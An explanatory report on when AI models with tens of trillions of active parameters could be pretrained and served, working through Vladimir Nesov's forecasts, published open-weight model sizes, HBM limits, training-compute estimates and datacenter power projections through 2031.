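# When models with tens of trillions of active parameters could be pretrained, and the hardware limits on the date

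## What is being forecast: active parameters, total parameters and memory

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. Developers first pretrain them, adjusting the network on a very large body of text and code until it is good at predicting what comes next, and then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. For several years, much of the progress came from pretraining larger networks on more text with more computation. How soon the next large increase in size can come depends on chips, memory, data and construction schedules. The most detailed public forecasts of it come from Vladimir Nesov, an analyst who writes on the forum LessWrong. He works from company announcements, supply-chain reports and rumours, because the leading developers mostly keep the sizes of their models secret.

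The year-end review *AI in 2025* (2025) at first misreported Nesov as expecting no further big jump in pretraining, to about 30 trillion (30T) active parameters, until about 2029. Nesov replied in the comments that he had meant 30T total parameters. His date, about 2029 or perhaps late 2028, was for when Nvidia's chips could run such models efficiently for users, rather than for when the models could be pretrained. He added that Google's Ironwood chips could do this for large numbers of users in late 2026 or early 2027.

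The corrected text of *AI in 2025* gives 30T total parameters on Nvidia hardware in late 2028. It still describes a jump in pretraining, although Nesov wrote about serving, and a later line still describes chips as unable to handle "trillions of active parameters". It is easy to confuse active with total parameters, and doing so changes the size of the model by a factor of eight.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

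A parameter, or weight, is one of the adjustable numbers inside the network. A token is the unit of text the network processes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. During pretraining, software feeds the network trillions of tokens in sequences, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOPs (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second, measures a chip's speed.

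The standard estimate for a training run is

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. MatX, a chip company, traces the formula to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Two of the six operations go into making the prediction, and the other four into working out how to correct each parameter. Where a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

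Nesov's fullest forecast, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, written in 2026, starts from a guess that the largest training runs behind 2026 models used 1.3e27 FLOPs (13 followed by 26 zeros). He concludes that this much compute calls for 1.3T active parameters and 160T training tokens. At six FLOPs per active parameter per token, such a run would use about 1.25e27 FLOPs, which matches his guess to within rounding. A developer who doubles the active parameters will also want about twice as many tokens, so the compute for a well-proportioned run grows with the square of the active parameters.

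Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model produces attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Raschka (2025) notes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that developers apply reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers mainly to mathematics and code. This stage matters for a forecast of model size because the model must generate a huge number of attempts token by token, which is the same work the hardware does when serving users. *AI in 2025* credits Nesov with the point that a model that is awkward to serve is therefore also awkward to improve with reinforcement learning.

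### Active and total parameters

In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides its largest layers into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Active parameters are the ones a given token passes through, which in an MoE model are the chosen experts plus the parts that all tokens share. Total parameters are all the parameters the model stores. Nesov uses "sparsity" to mean total parameters divided by active parameters, so a model with 1T active parameters at 8x sparsity has 8T in total.

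A model uses about two FLOPs per active parameter to predict each token, regardless of how many experts are inactive. All of its parameters must still be held in memory, because the next token may go to any expert, and a system that handles hundreds of requests at once will use nearly all of the experts at every step. Developers accept the extra memory because a sparse model learns more from the same amount of arithmetic. Nesov estimates from published experiments that a model with 8x sparsity matches a dense model trained with about three times the compute.

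The review mistakenly reported a total parameter count as an active one. In the comment it summarised, Nesov had described one model with about 4T active parameters and about 30T in total, a sparsity of about 8x. The review gave both figures as active parameters, so it described two models, with a jump from 4T to 30T between them.

A model with 30T active parameters at 8x sparsity would store 240T. By the square rule, it would also need 64 times the training compute of a model with 30T in total, assuming unlimited fresh text. Nesov's 2026 forecast of 22T active parameters for a 2029 model comes from a separate calculation based on compute and data, so it does not show that the original report was right. Calculating the active count from the total requires knowing the sparsity, since 240T in total means 30T active at 8x sparsity but 8T at 30x.

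### What has to fit in memory

An AI chip holds very little data itself and keeps the rest beside it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that it can read very quickly. Lockwood, in notes on how models generate output, writes that the process consists mostly of repeatedly loading the weights and a record of the text so far from HBM, so the memory's speed matters as well as its size. NVIDIA lists 13.4 terabytes (TB) of HBM for its GB200 rack, with a combined bandwidth of 576 TB per second, and 17 TB of ordinary processor memory at 14 TB per second. Nesov leaves out the ordinary memory because it is about 40 times slower. Some published figures include both kinds. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* gives a combined 40 TB for the successor rack, the GB300, whereas Nesov counts 20 TB of HBM.

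The memory needed to store the weights depends on the number format. FP8 uses 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. FP4 uses 4 bits, which can represent so few values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with their negatives) that the weights must be rescaled in small groups to stay accurate. Nvidia's variant, NVFP4, adds one 8-bit scale for every 16 values. This raises storage to 4.5 bits per parameter, so FP8 weights take about 1.8 times as much memory as NVFP4 weights. Nvidia reports a loss of 1% or less on key language tasks after converting DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open reasoning model, from FP8 to NVFP4. This is the vendor's own test on one model, though the format is already used for serving.

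There is less evidence that FP4 works for training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details efficiency of the NVFP4 format for LLM training*, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10T tokens in this format and closely matched an FP8 baseline. A model with 1.3T active parameters would be about a hundred times larger. Nesov assumes FP8 for pretraining throughout.

The KV cache is the record of the text so far. It stores intermediate values, called keys and values, that the model computes for every token it has read or written and needs again for later tokens. Storing them avoids recomputing them, but each request needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the text. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the example of LLaMA 2-13B, an older open model with 13 billion parameters. Its weights take 26 gigabytes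 (GB) at 16 bits each. The cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB, so the caches for four such requests take more memory than the weights. Newer designs make the cache several times smaller, but they also have to handle much longer texts. Nesov's working rule is to give half of the HBM to weights and half to caches.

Large models need many chips, and the connections between chips determine how much of their memory a model can use as one pool. A scale-up system is a group of chips with links so fast that it works almost as a single machine. The slower scale-out network joins these groups across a datacenter. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* reports that each chip in a 72-chip scale-up rack can send 900 GB per second to the others, while its network card for traffic outside the rack runs at 400 gigabits per second. That is 50 GB per second, or one-eighteenth as much. A model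 can extend over a few scale-up systems without much harm, but one that needs many of them will generate text slowly or expensively.

Nesov therefore counts HBM per scale-up system rather than per chip. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research arm, also emphasises memory. It treats memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the overhead of synchronising chips as the fundamental limits on serving.

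When Nesov wrote in 2025 that "Rubin Ultra NVL576" would let Nvidia's customers serve 30T models, he meant a single planned rack of 144 chip packages. The Decoder reports that Nvidia now uses NVL576 for eight linked racks of 72 chips each, and calls the 144-chip rack Kyber.

### A worked example

Nesov's model of 2026 has 1.3T active parameters at 8x sparsity, so about 10T in total. The table compares it with the model Nesov meant in his correction and the one the review first described, all at 8x sparsity. The memory figures cover only the weights, at half a byte per parameter in FP4 and one byte in FP8. An eight-chip H100 server, the standard machine of 2023 and 2024, has 640 GB of HBM according to NVIDIA. For the GB200 rack, the table uses 13.4 TB, which Nesov rounds up to 14 TB.

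| Model | Active | Total | Weights in FP4 | Weights in FP8 | H100 servers to hold FP4 weights | GB200 racks to hold FP4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's largest model of 2026 | 1.3T | 10T | 5 TB | 10 TB | 8 | 0.4 |
| "30T total" (the correction) | 3.8T | 30T | 15 TB | 30 TB | 24 | 1.1 |
| "30T active" (as first reported) | 30T | 240T | 120 TB | 240 TB | 188 | 9 |

On H100 servers, the 10T model's weights alone would take up eight scale-up systems. One GB200 rack holds them in FP4 with about 8 TB left for caches, or somewhat less with the extra half bit per weight that NVFP4 needs. In FP8 the weights fill three quarters of the rack, and Nesov would use two racks. The 30T model's weights don't fit in one GB200 rack even in FP4, and its caches need about as much memory as the weights. The 240T model is out of reach for this generation of hardware.

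### Three dates

A question such as "when will there be a 30T model?" can have three answers, depending on whether it means training, serving or release.

A model becomes trainable when a developer has enough data and a cluster that can perform the required FLOPs in a few months. Nesov assumes three months of pretraining at 40% of the chips' rated speed. Training takes far more memory than serving. For a 13-billion-parameter model, How To Scale Your Model gives 40 GB for the parameters, 100 GB for the optimiser state and about 2.5 TB for stored intermediate results. But no user is waiting for each token during training, so only total tokens per second matters. Developers can therefore spread the work over a whole datacenter in ways that would make a chatbot too slow to use.

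Serving a model at acceptable speed and cost is a separate hurdle. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a rough rule that a dense model's speed falls with the square root of its parameter count, so a model four times as large generates text half as fast on the same type of chip. The developer also needs enough suitable systems for all its users. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov imagined xAI and OpenAI each finishing a model of about 6T total parameters in January 2026. With fewer users, xAI could offer its model to all of them at a reasonable price, while OpenAI would have to limit demand with high prices or rate limits for months, until it had more racks. New hardware also takes time to accumulate. By Nesov's account, the GB200 rack came out in 2024, but gigawatt-scale installations followed only in 2026.

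A company decides when to release a model, and may do so before or after the serving date. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, before it could have had many GB200 racks. Nesov guesses that the model had about 7T total parameters, a figure OpenAI has not disclosed. At that size, it would have needed five eight-chip B200 servers and could have produced at most 44 tokens per second. *AI in 2025* attributes the model's removal from OpenAI's API by the end of the year to the cost of serving it. The same review mentions the opposite case, an experimental OpenAI reasoning model that did well in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and then went unreleased for about five months.

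Nesov's original date of 2029 was for serving the models, on one supplier's hardware and by companies with very large user bases. In his forecasts, the compute a developer can devote to one run and the stock of training data determine how many active parameters are worth training. The HBM in a scale-up system, or in a few of them joined together, limits total parameters and therefore sparsity. The date then depends on how quickly suppliers and builders can produce enough chips, racks and datacenters to provide both the compute and the memory. In his 2026 account, memory was the tightest constraint on the models of 2024, and pretraining compute is the tightest from 2028.

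## How large the biggest models are today

Nesov's forecast starts from a 2026 model with 1.3T active parameters, a size he calculated from a guess about training compute. Models with published dimensions have far fewer active parameters. The most in any model described below is 104 billion (104B), about a twelfth of Nesov's figure. Outsiders have to estimate the sizes of the leading companies' models.

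### Models with published weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and count them, so these models are the firmest evidence of model size.

The largest of them is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The launch announcement by Kimi (2026) gives 2.8T total parameters but no active count. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* and the paper *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) both put the active count at 104B. The paper examined the configuration Moonshot released with the weights.

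*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size as 1.6T total parameters, with 49B active. Mistral describes its Large 4 as a 1T model, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, adds that 49B are active. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550B total and 55B active, according to Raschka, who takes the figures from the company's technical report. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists the active count of a newer, smaller DeepSeek model as "8B/16B". The table also includes two previous-generation models, from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) and Mistral (2025).

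| Model | Total | Active | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 27x |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 33x |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1T | 49B | 20x |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1T | 32B | 31x |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675B | 41B | 16x |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552B | 8B/16B | 35x to 69x |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | 55B | 10x |

The share of experts used per token is a poor guide to the active parameter count. Kimi K3 has about 100B active parameters, twice the roughly 50B implied by sending each token to 16 of its 896 experts (1.8%). The difference comes from the parameters that every token uses.

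Open-weight models have grown steadily. Moonshot roughly tripled its total and active parameter counts in the year between K2 and K3. Mistral's total count rose by half in ten months, and its active count by a fifth. DeepSeek instead released a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, with about a third of V4-Pro's total parameters and at most a third of its active ones.

These developers also train with far less compute than Nesov attributes to the leading companies. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33T tokens, which takes about 1e25 FLOPs at six FLOPs per active parameter per token. Nesov's guess for the largest runs behind 2026 models is 130 times as much. He thinks the Chinese companies choose few active parameters because they lack pretraining compute or cannot afford to serve more, and that they keep totals near 1T to suit older servers. Kimi K3 is too large for such servers, and Moonshot recommends running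 it on systems of 64 or more linked chips. The open-weight models therefore give a minimum size for the largest models, but little evidence of how much larger a richer company's models are.

### Musk's figures for Grok

Elon Musk has posted parameter counts for several Grok models made by his company xAI. In April 2026 he listed models of 6T and 10T parameters among those in training on Colossus 2, xAI's newest datacenter. The Grok models whose sizes he posted over the following months were much smaller.

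The first was a base model called V9-Medium, with 1.5T parameters. It was about three times the size of xAI's production model at the time, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). In July, Musk said Grok 4.5 had 1.5T parameters and Grok 4.6, which was still in training, had 2T, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). In September, he said Grok 4.8 had 2.5T, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

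Musk gave one number for each model, presumably its total parameter count, which is the figure developers usually advertise. With sparsity of 10x to 33x, Grok 4.8 would have 75B to 250B of its 2.5T parameters active, in the same range as Kimi K3.

Nobody outside xAI can check these numbers, and Musk's timelines for unfinished models have been unreliable. On 14 September he expected Grok 4.8 to finish training that week and start reinforcement learning. Eight weeks later it was still in reinforcement learning and unreleased, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Musk said then that the next major version, Grok 5, should overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", which would mean January or February 2027. The article gives no size for Grok 5. One of the two large models from the April list may become Grok 5, or xAI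 may have dropped both.

The Grok figures are still useful for judging estimates of other companies' models. Nesov assumes that the largest runs behind 2026 models use a cluster of about 200,000 chips, and from that he estimates a model of 10T total parameters. xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of about that size, but the later models for which Musk gave sizes have at most a quarter as many total parameters. A company with enough chips for a 10T model can use them for something else, such as more training tokens, more reinforcement learning or several models at once.

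### Estimating size from training compute

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models without publishing the weights. The best-known size figure for one of these closed models is the 2023 rumour that GPT-4 has 1.8T total parameters. Nesov estimates the size of newer models from the compute a developer probably used.

The number of chips and their rated speed, with his usual three months at 40% utilisation, give C, the FLOPs in the run. He then assumes that the developer chose the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters, meaning the one that gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed number of FLOPs. Calling that ratio r, the formula for training compute becomes

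active parameters ≈ √(C / 6r)

Nesov takes r to be 120 at 8x sparsity and 240 at 30x. Finally, multiplying the active parameter count by the sparsity gives the total parameter count.

Nesov estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1e25 FLOPs, based on rumours that it used 20,000 to 25,000 A100 chips, an Nvidia model older than the H100. This implies 170B active parameters and, at 8x sparsity, about 1.4T in total. That is close to the rumoured 1.8T, although the chip count is also a rumour. The same method gives 0.9T active and 7.2T total parameters for a model with the compute he assumes for GPT-4.5. For 2026, it gives 1.3T active and 10T total, the figures he starts from. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is probably a model of this size, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is too. Mythos 5 is also rumoured to have about 10T total parameters.

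Mistral Large 4 can be used to test the method because its size is public. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. With Nesov's assumptions about speed and utilisation, those chips could perform about 4e25 FLOPs in FP8 in that time. The formula predicts between 170B and 240B active parameters, depending on sparsity, but the true number is 49B. If Mistral trained in a 16-bit format, the available compute would halve and the prediction would fall to between 120B and 170B, still more than twice the true number. Some of the two months may also have been spent on work other than pretraining.

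DeepSeek gives both the active parameters and the training tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is enough to calculate its training compute. For that compute, the formula predicts 82B active parameters, but the model has 49B. DeepSeek used about 670 tokens per active parameter, nearly three times Nesov's ratio for a model this sparse. Training a smaller model on more text than the optimum somewhat lowers quality for the same compute, but makes the finished model cheaper to run.

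The leading companies have the same reason to do this, because they serve far more users. If Anthropic had spent 1.3e27 FLOPs in DeepSeek's proportions, Mythos 5 would have about 570B active parameters rather than the 1.3T Nesov estimates. It would also have needed about 380T training tokens, well over twice as many as his estimate implies, and there might not be enough good text for that. The largest 2026 models could therefore have half as many active parameters as Nesov estimates, even if he is right about the compute.

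Nesov's total parameter count is less certain than his active count, because he assumes 8x sparsity for 2026 and every model in the table is sparser than that. At 30x sparsity, the same compute would call for slightly fewer active parameters, about 0.95T, but nearly three times as many in total, about 29T.

### Estimating size from price, speed and ability

Developers publish their prices per million tokens, which are somewhat related to model size. A chip can process many input tokens at once, so the cost of input depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic, and therefore on the number of active parameters. The cost of output depends more on reading memory, including the caches for long texts.

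The price also includes whatever margin the developer chooses. Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Mistral charges $0.70 and $2.10 for Large 4. K3 has about twice the active parameters and nearly three times the total, yet costs four times as much for input and seven times as much for output. The list price can also overstate what users pay, because Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for input it has already processed and cached, and it says that more than 90% of input in coding work qualifies.

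Nesov lists Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens, twice the price of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and guesses that Anthropic keeps more than 70% of that as gross margin. If price were proportional to active parameters, K3's price would imply about 350B for Mythos 5 and Large 4's would imply about 700B, both well below Nesov's estimate of 1.3T. This is weak evidence that the estimate is too high, because Anthropic could serve a 1.3T model at that price if its chips do arithmetic more cheaply than Moonshot's, or if Moonshot has a larger margin.

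Output speed also depends on size. Nesov's limit of 44 tokens per second for GPT-4.5 assumes 7T total parameters, and he adds that if the model was faster than that, it was probably smaller.

Estimating a model's size from its speed requires knowing the hardware and the software. Nesov assumes that speculative decoding, in which a component that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together, triples the speed. Under Epoch AI's square-root rule, an outsider unaware of a threefold speed-up would underestimate the parameter count by a factor of nine.

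A model with more active parameters can be faster than one with fewer, as a test that Raschka describes shows. NVIDIA ran four open-weight models in the same number format on GB200 hardware and compared their maximum throughput, the rate at which a system produces tokens for all its users together. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the most active parameters and was the fastest. It produced 4.8 times as many tokens as Kimi-K2.6, which has 32B active parameters, and 1.6 times as many as Qwen3.5, which has 17B active parameters and fewer total parameters than Nemotron. Raschka points out that NVIDIA was testing its own model and used different serving software for it. Software can also affect the speed that an outsider measures for a closed model, and the outsider isn't told which software is running.

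A model's ability is also a poor guide to its size. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash performs about as well as the base version of V4-Pro, which has about three times as many total parameters and at least three times as many active ones. Better data and design can make up for a large difference in size within a few months, so a strong new closed model may be no larger than the one it replaces.

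There is even less evidence about the size of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. Before its release, a commenter on Nesov's forecast had read that GPT-6 would be "a 10T model", but gave no source and did not say whether 10T was the total or active parameter count. It would more likely be the total, given how developers advertise their models. At 8x sparsity, that would again mean about 1.3T active parameters.

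### The distance to tens of trillions

No published figure puts a model at even 200B active parameters, unless Musk's numbers for Grok meant active parameters, which is unlikely. The case for a current model with more than 1T active parameters rests on Nesov's estimate of training compute and on rumours that may not be independent of such estimates. More than 1T is a reasonable guess for the companies with the most chips, but the checks against Mistral, DeepSeek and published prices all suggest that it is more likely to be too high than too low.

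A model with 20T active parameters would be 15 times as large as Nesov's 2026 model, 35 times as large as one with 570B, and nearly 200 times as large as Kimi K3. By the square rule, even the 15-fold increase would take more than 200 times the compute Nesov assumes for 2026.

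## How much pretraining compute each year's clusters supply

Nesov expects compute for the largest pretraining run to grow about 60-fold from 2026 to 2029 and 170-fold by 2031. Both fall short of the 200-fold increase that a model with 20T active parameters would need if data were unlimited. He still forecasts 22T active parameters for 2029, because he thinks a shortage of fresh text will push developers to train larger models on the same data several times. He bases his compute figures on estimates of how many gigawatts (GW) of electricity an AI company will have, how much of that it will give to one pretraining run, and how many chips that power can run.

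### From gigawatts to FLOPs

The compute available for a run is

training FLOPs = compute dies × FLOP/s per die × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks use Blackwell chips. Each rack holds 72 packages with two compute dies each, for a total of 144 dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Nesov estimates that a rack draws 140 to 180 kilowatts (kW), plus perhaps a tenth more for networking, so one gigawatt can run between 730,000 and 930,000 dies. His example is OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 800,000 dies.

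Each Blackwell die performs 2.5e15 FLOP/s in FP8. With Nesov's usual three months (7.9 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, a site like Abilene supplies

800,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 ≈ 6.3e27 FLOPs

The low and high die counts give 5.8e27 and 7.3e27, and Nesov uses 6e27. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Abilene at 824 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. If all 800,000 dies are running there, each rack accounts for 148 kW, close to the low end of Nesov's range.

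The utilisation, the length of the run and the number format are assumptions about what developers will do. A six-month run would double the total. Training in a 16-bit format would halve the total on Blackwell and cut it by more than three quarters on Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Rubin does FP8 arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, and Nesov takes this as a sign that even the largest models will train in FP8. If they don't, his figure for 2029, the first year in which he relies on Rubin, falls from 8e28 FLOPs to about 1.8e28.

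### Nesov's series from 2026 to 2031

The table gives the series Nesov published in June 2026. Each model trains on chips installed by the end of the previous year, so the second column shows a company's total power at that point. Feynman is Nvidia's chip generation after Rubin.

| Model of | Company's total power | Power for the run | Share | Chips | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | 15–30% | 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 | 1.3e27 |
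| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | 25–33% | Blackwell or Trainium 2 | 6e27 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 30% | Blackwell | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 29% | Rubin | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 25% | Rubin | 1e29 |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 28% | Feynman | 2.2e29 |

Pretraining compute rises about fourfold a year until 2029 but hardly at all in 2030. Nesov expects companies to need their newest Feynman systems for serving then, which leaves Rubin chips for pretraining.

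For the company total at the end of 2026, Nesov combined supplier contracts with remarks by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel expected Anthropic to have more than 2 GW by then, and Nesov raised this to about 3 GW. The 10 GW total for the end of 2027 also comes from an interview with Patel. For the three later years, Nesov calculated one company's share himself from a SemiAnalysis estimate of worldwide AI compute. The power he assigns to each training run is a guess, as are Feynman's speed and power draw.

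In the same interview, Patel gave a higher figure of 5 to 6 GW for Anthropic at the end of 2026. That figure includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude to their own cloud customers. Nesov leaves those chips out because they matter less for research and training.

### How much of a company's power one run can take

OpenAI has disclosed that it had 0.2 GW of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports these figures and cites an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Both companies are within Nesov's range of 1 to 2 GW. A 0.3 GW run would have taken 16% of OpenAI's power or 21% of Anthropic's, but Nesov allows a run 25% to 33% of the power in later years. If the share stayed at its 2026 level, the 2028 run would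 get at most about 2 GW, and 1.1e28 to 1.4e28 FLOPs instead of 2e28.

A company could devote the larger share to a run. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use. A three-month run on 30% of a company's chips uses only 7.5% of a year's compute, so a run on Nesov's scale is compatible with Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

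Customer demand, however, gives companies a reason to use less of their compute for pretraining. In May 2026, two Epoch AI researchers estimated that the number of tokens the world can serve was growing 3x to 4x a year while demand was growing about 10x (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic also says in its prospectus that customer demand exceeds its available compute. While a company uses a gigawatt for a three-month pretraining run, it can't sell that capacity or use it for reinforcement learning.

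### The trend in past training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOPs, as the largest known run.

If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, released in mid-2025, it would reach 2.5e27 FLOPs in 2026, 6e28 in 2028 and 3e29 in 2029. Nesov's figures are about a half, a third and a quarter of these. Even growth of 4x a year would give 1.3e29 in 2029, so his series is cautious by this measure. The trend is less certain for recent years because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. The trend also covers all training, not just pretraining.

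A training run can also use much less compute than its cluster could supply. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 40% of the 1.3e27 FLOPs that Nesov's formula gives for a cluster of the size xAI used.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study and how its limits have held up

In August 2024, when measured growth in training compute was 4x a year, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether power, chips, data or communication delays would stop that growth before 2030. It concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOPs would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI, which published the paper, expected developers to reach the limit on power first, followed by the limit on chip production.

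The researchers based their power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4e25 FLOPs on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOPs is 5,000 times larger. They expected chips to become four times as efficient, FP8 to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would then need about 200 times as much power, or 6 GW. They thought a single campus could supply 1 to 5 GW by 2030 and a network of distant campuses 2 to 45 GW.

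Nesov estimates that the clusters of late 2030 will supply 2.2e29 FLOPs, nearly the same compute at nearly the same time as in the 2024 study. He assumes 11 GW for three months, while the study assumes 6 GW for about seven. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both use SemiAnalysis' datacenter figures.

The study's power forecast has been conservative so far. It projected that US power capacity for AI would grow 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, which implies 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later work suggests that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide by then. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, they would need about 18 GW. If half of that was in the United States, as Epoch AI has assumed elsewhere, the country had about 9 GW.

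Nesov's forecast departs much further from that path. By the end of 2027, the study's growth rate gives 14 GW for all AI companies in the country combined, whereas Nesov expects 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Some of that capacity will be abroad, but his forecast still requires construction to go much faster than utilities were planning for in 2024. The study allowed for faster construction, noting that developers could build gas plants in under two years if they were willing to pay. xAI did something similar when the Memphis grid could not supply its Colossus 2 datacenter. It bought a mothballed power station across the state line in Mississippi, according to the Kyrgyz news agency 24.kg.

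The researchers correctly expected HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins compute dies to memory, to hold back chip production more than the dies themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that both were bottlenecks in 2025.

Production has still grown fast. The study estimated that a 2e29 run would need chips with the combined speed of almost 20 million H100s, or 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million H100-equivalents. Suppliers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI development, projects 100 million by December 2027. Reaching that total would take growth of about 2.2x a year, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5x a year. The supply needed for the study's 2030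 run may therefore exist two or three years early.

### Datacenters running and under construction

As of November 2026, the largest AI datacenter that Epoch AI tracks is New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 is second at 946 MW, and Abilene is third. These figures are for computing hardware only; cooling and power distribution add a fifth or more. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

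Power alone is a rough guide to training compute, because chips differ in efficiency. In June 2026 Epoch AI also estimated each site's computing capacity, with projections to early 2028. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and Abilene to reach 1 million in November. Under Nesov's assumptions, Colossus 2 could then supply 6.9e27 FLOPs in three months and Abilene 6.3e27. A single existing site could therefore supply the compute he estimates for a 2027 model, if its owner devoted the whole site to one run. xAI is unlikely to do this with Colossus 2, because it shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

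The 2028 run needs about 3.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites should be big enough by January 2028. QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa is projected to have 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 3.7 million in January 2028. The largest single sites projected for OpenAI and Anthropic by early 2028 have 2 million and 1.7 million, respectively, so those companies would have to link several campuses, as Google reportedly did to train Gemini Ultra.

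Nesov's estimate for 2029 assumes 5 GW of Rubin chips in one run. The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which it shares with OpenAI and which should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Adding OpenAI's planned 1,750 MW in New Mexico and the present capacity at Abilene brings the total to 4.8 GW, but Abilene's chips are Blackwell rather than Rubin. OpenAI would need more sites to supply 5 GW for one run and still have capacity for other work. There is still time to build them, since Colossus 2 went from no computing hardware in February 2025 to nearly full gigawatt scale in less than a year and a half. But the evidence for 5 GW in 2029 is much weaker than the evidence for 1 GW in 2027.

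### Contracts and capital spending

Spending can also be used to estimate a company's power capacity. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At the same price, that pays for about 3 GW. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, enough for an average of about 4 GW. Rental prices rose by around 30% during the year, so the actual capacity may be somewhat lower, but these estimates support Nesov's figure of 3 to 4 GW for the end of 2026.

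His figure of 10 GW for the end of 2027 is well supported for OpenAI, which internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts during that year. It also fits the AI 2027 forecast, in which the two or three largest companies each have 15% to 20% of the world's 100 million H100-equivalents. A company would need 15 to 20 GW of Blackwell chips, or 6 to 8 GW of Rubin chips, to reach that share.

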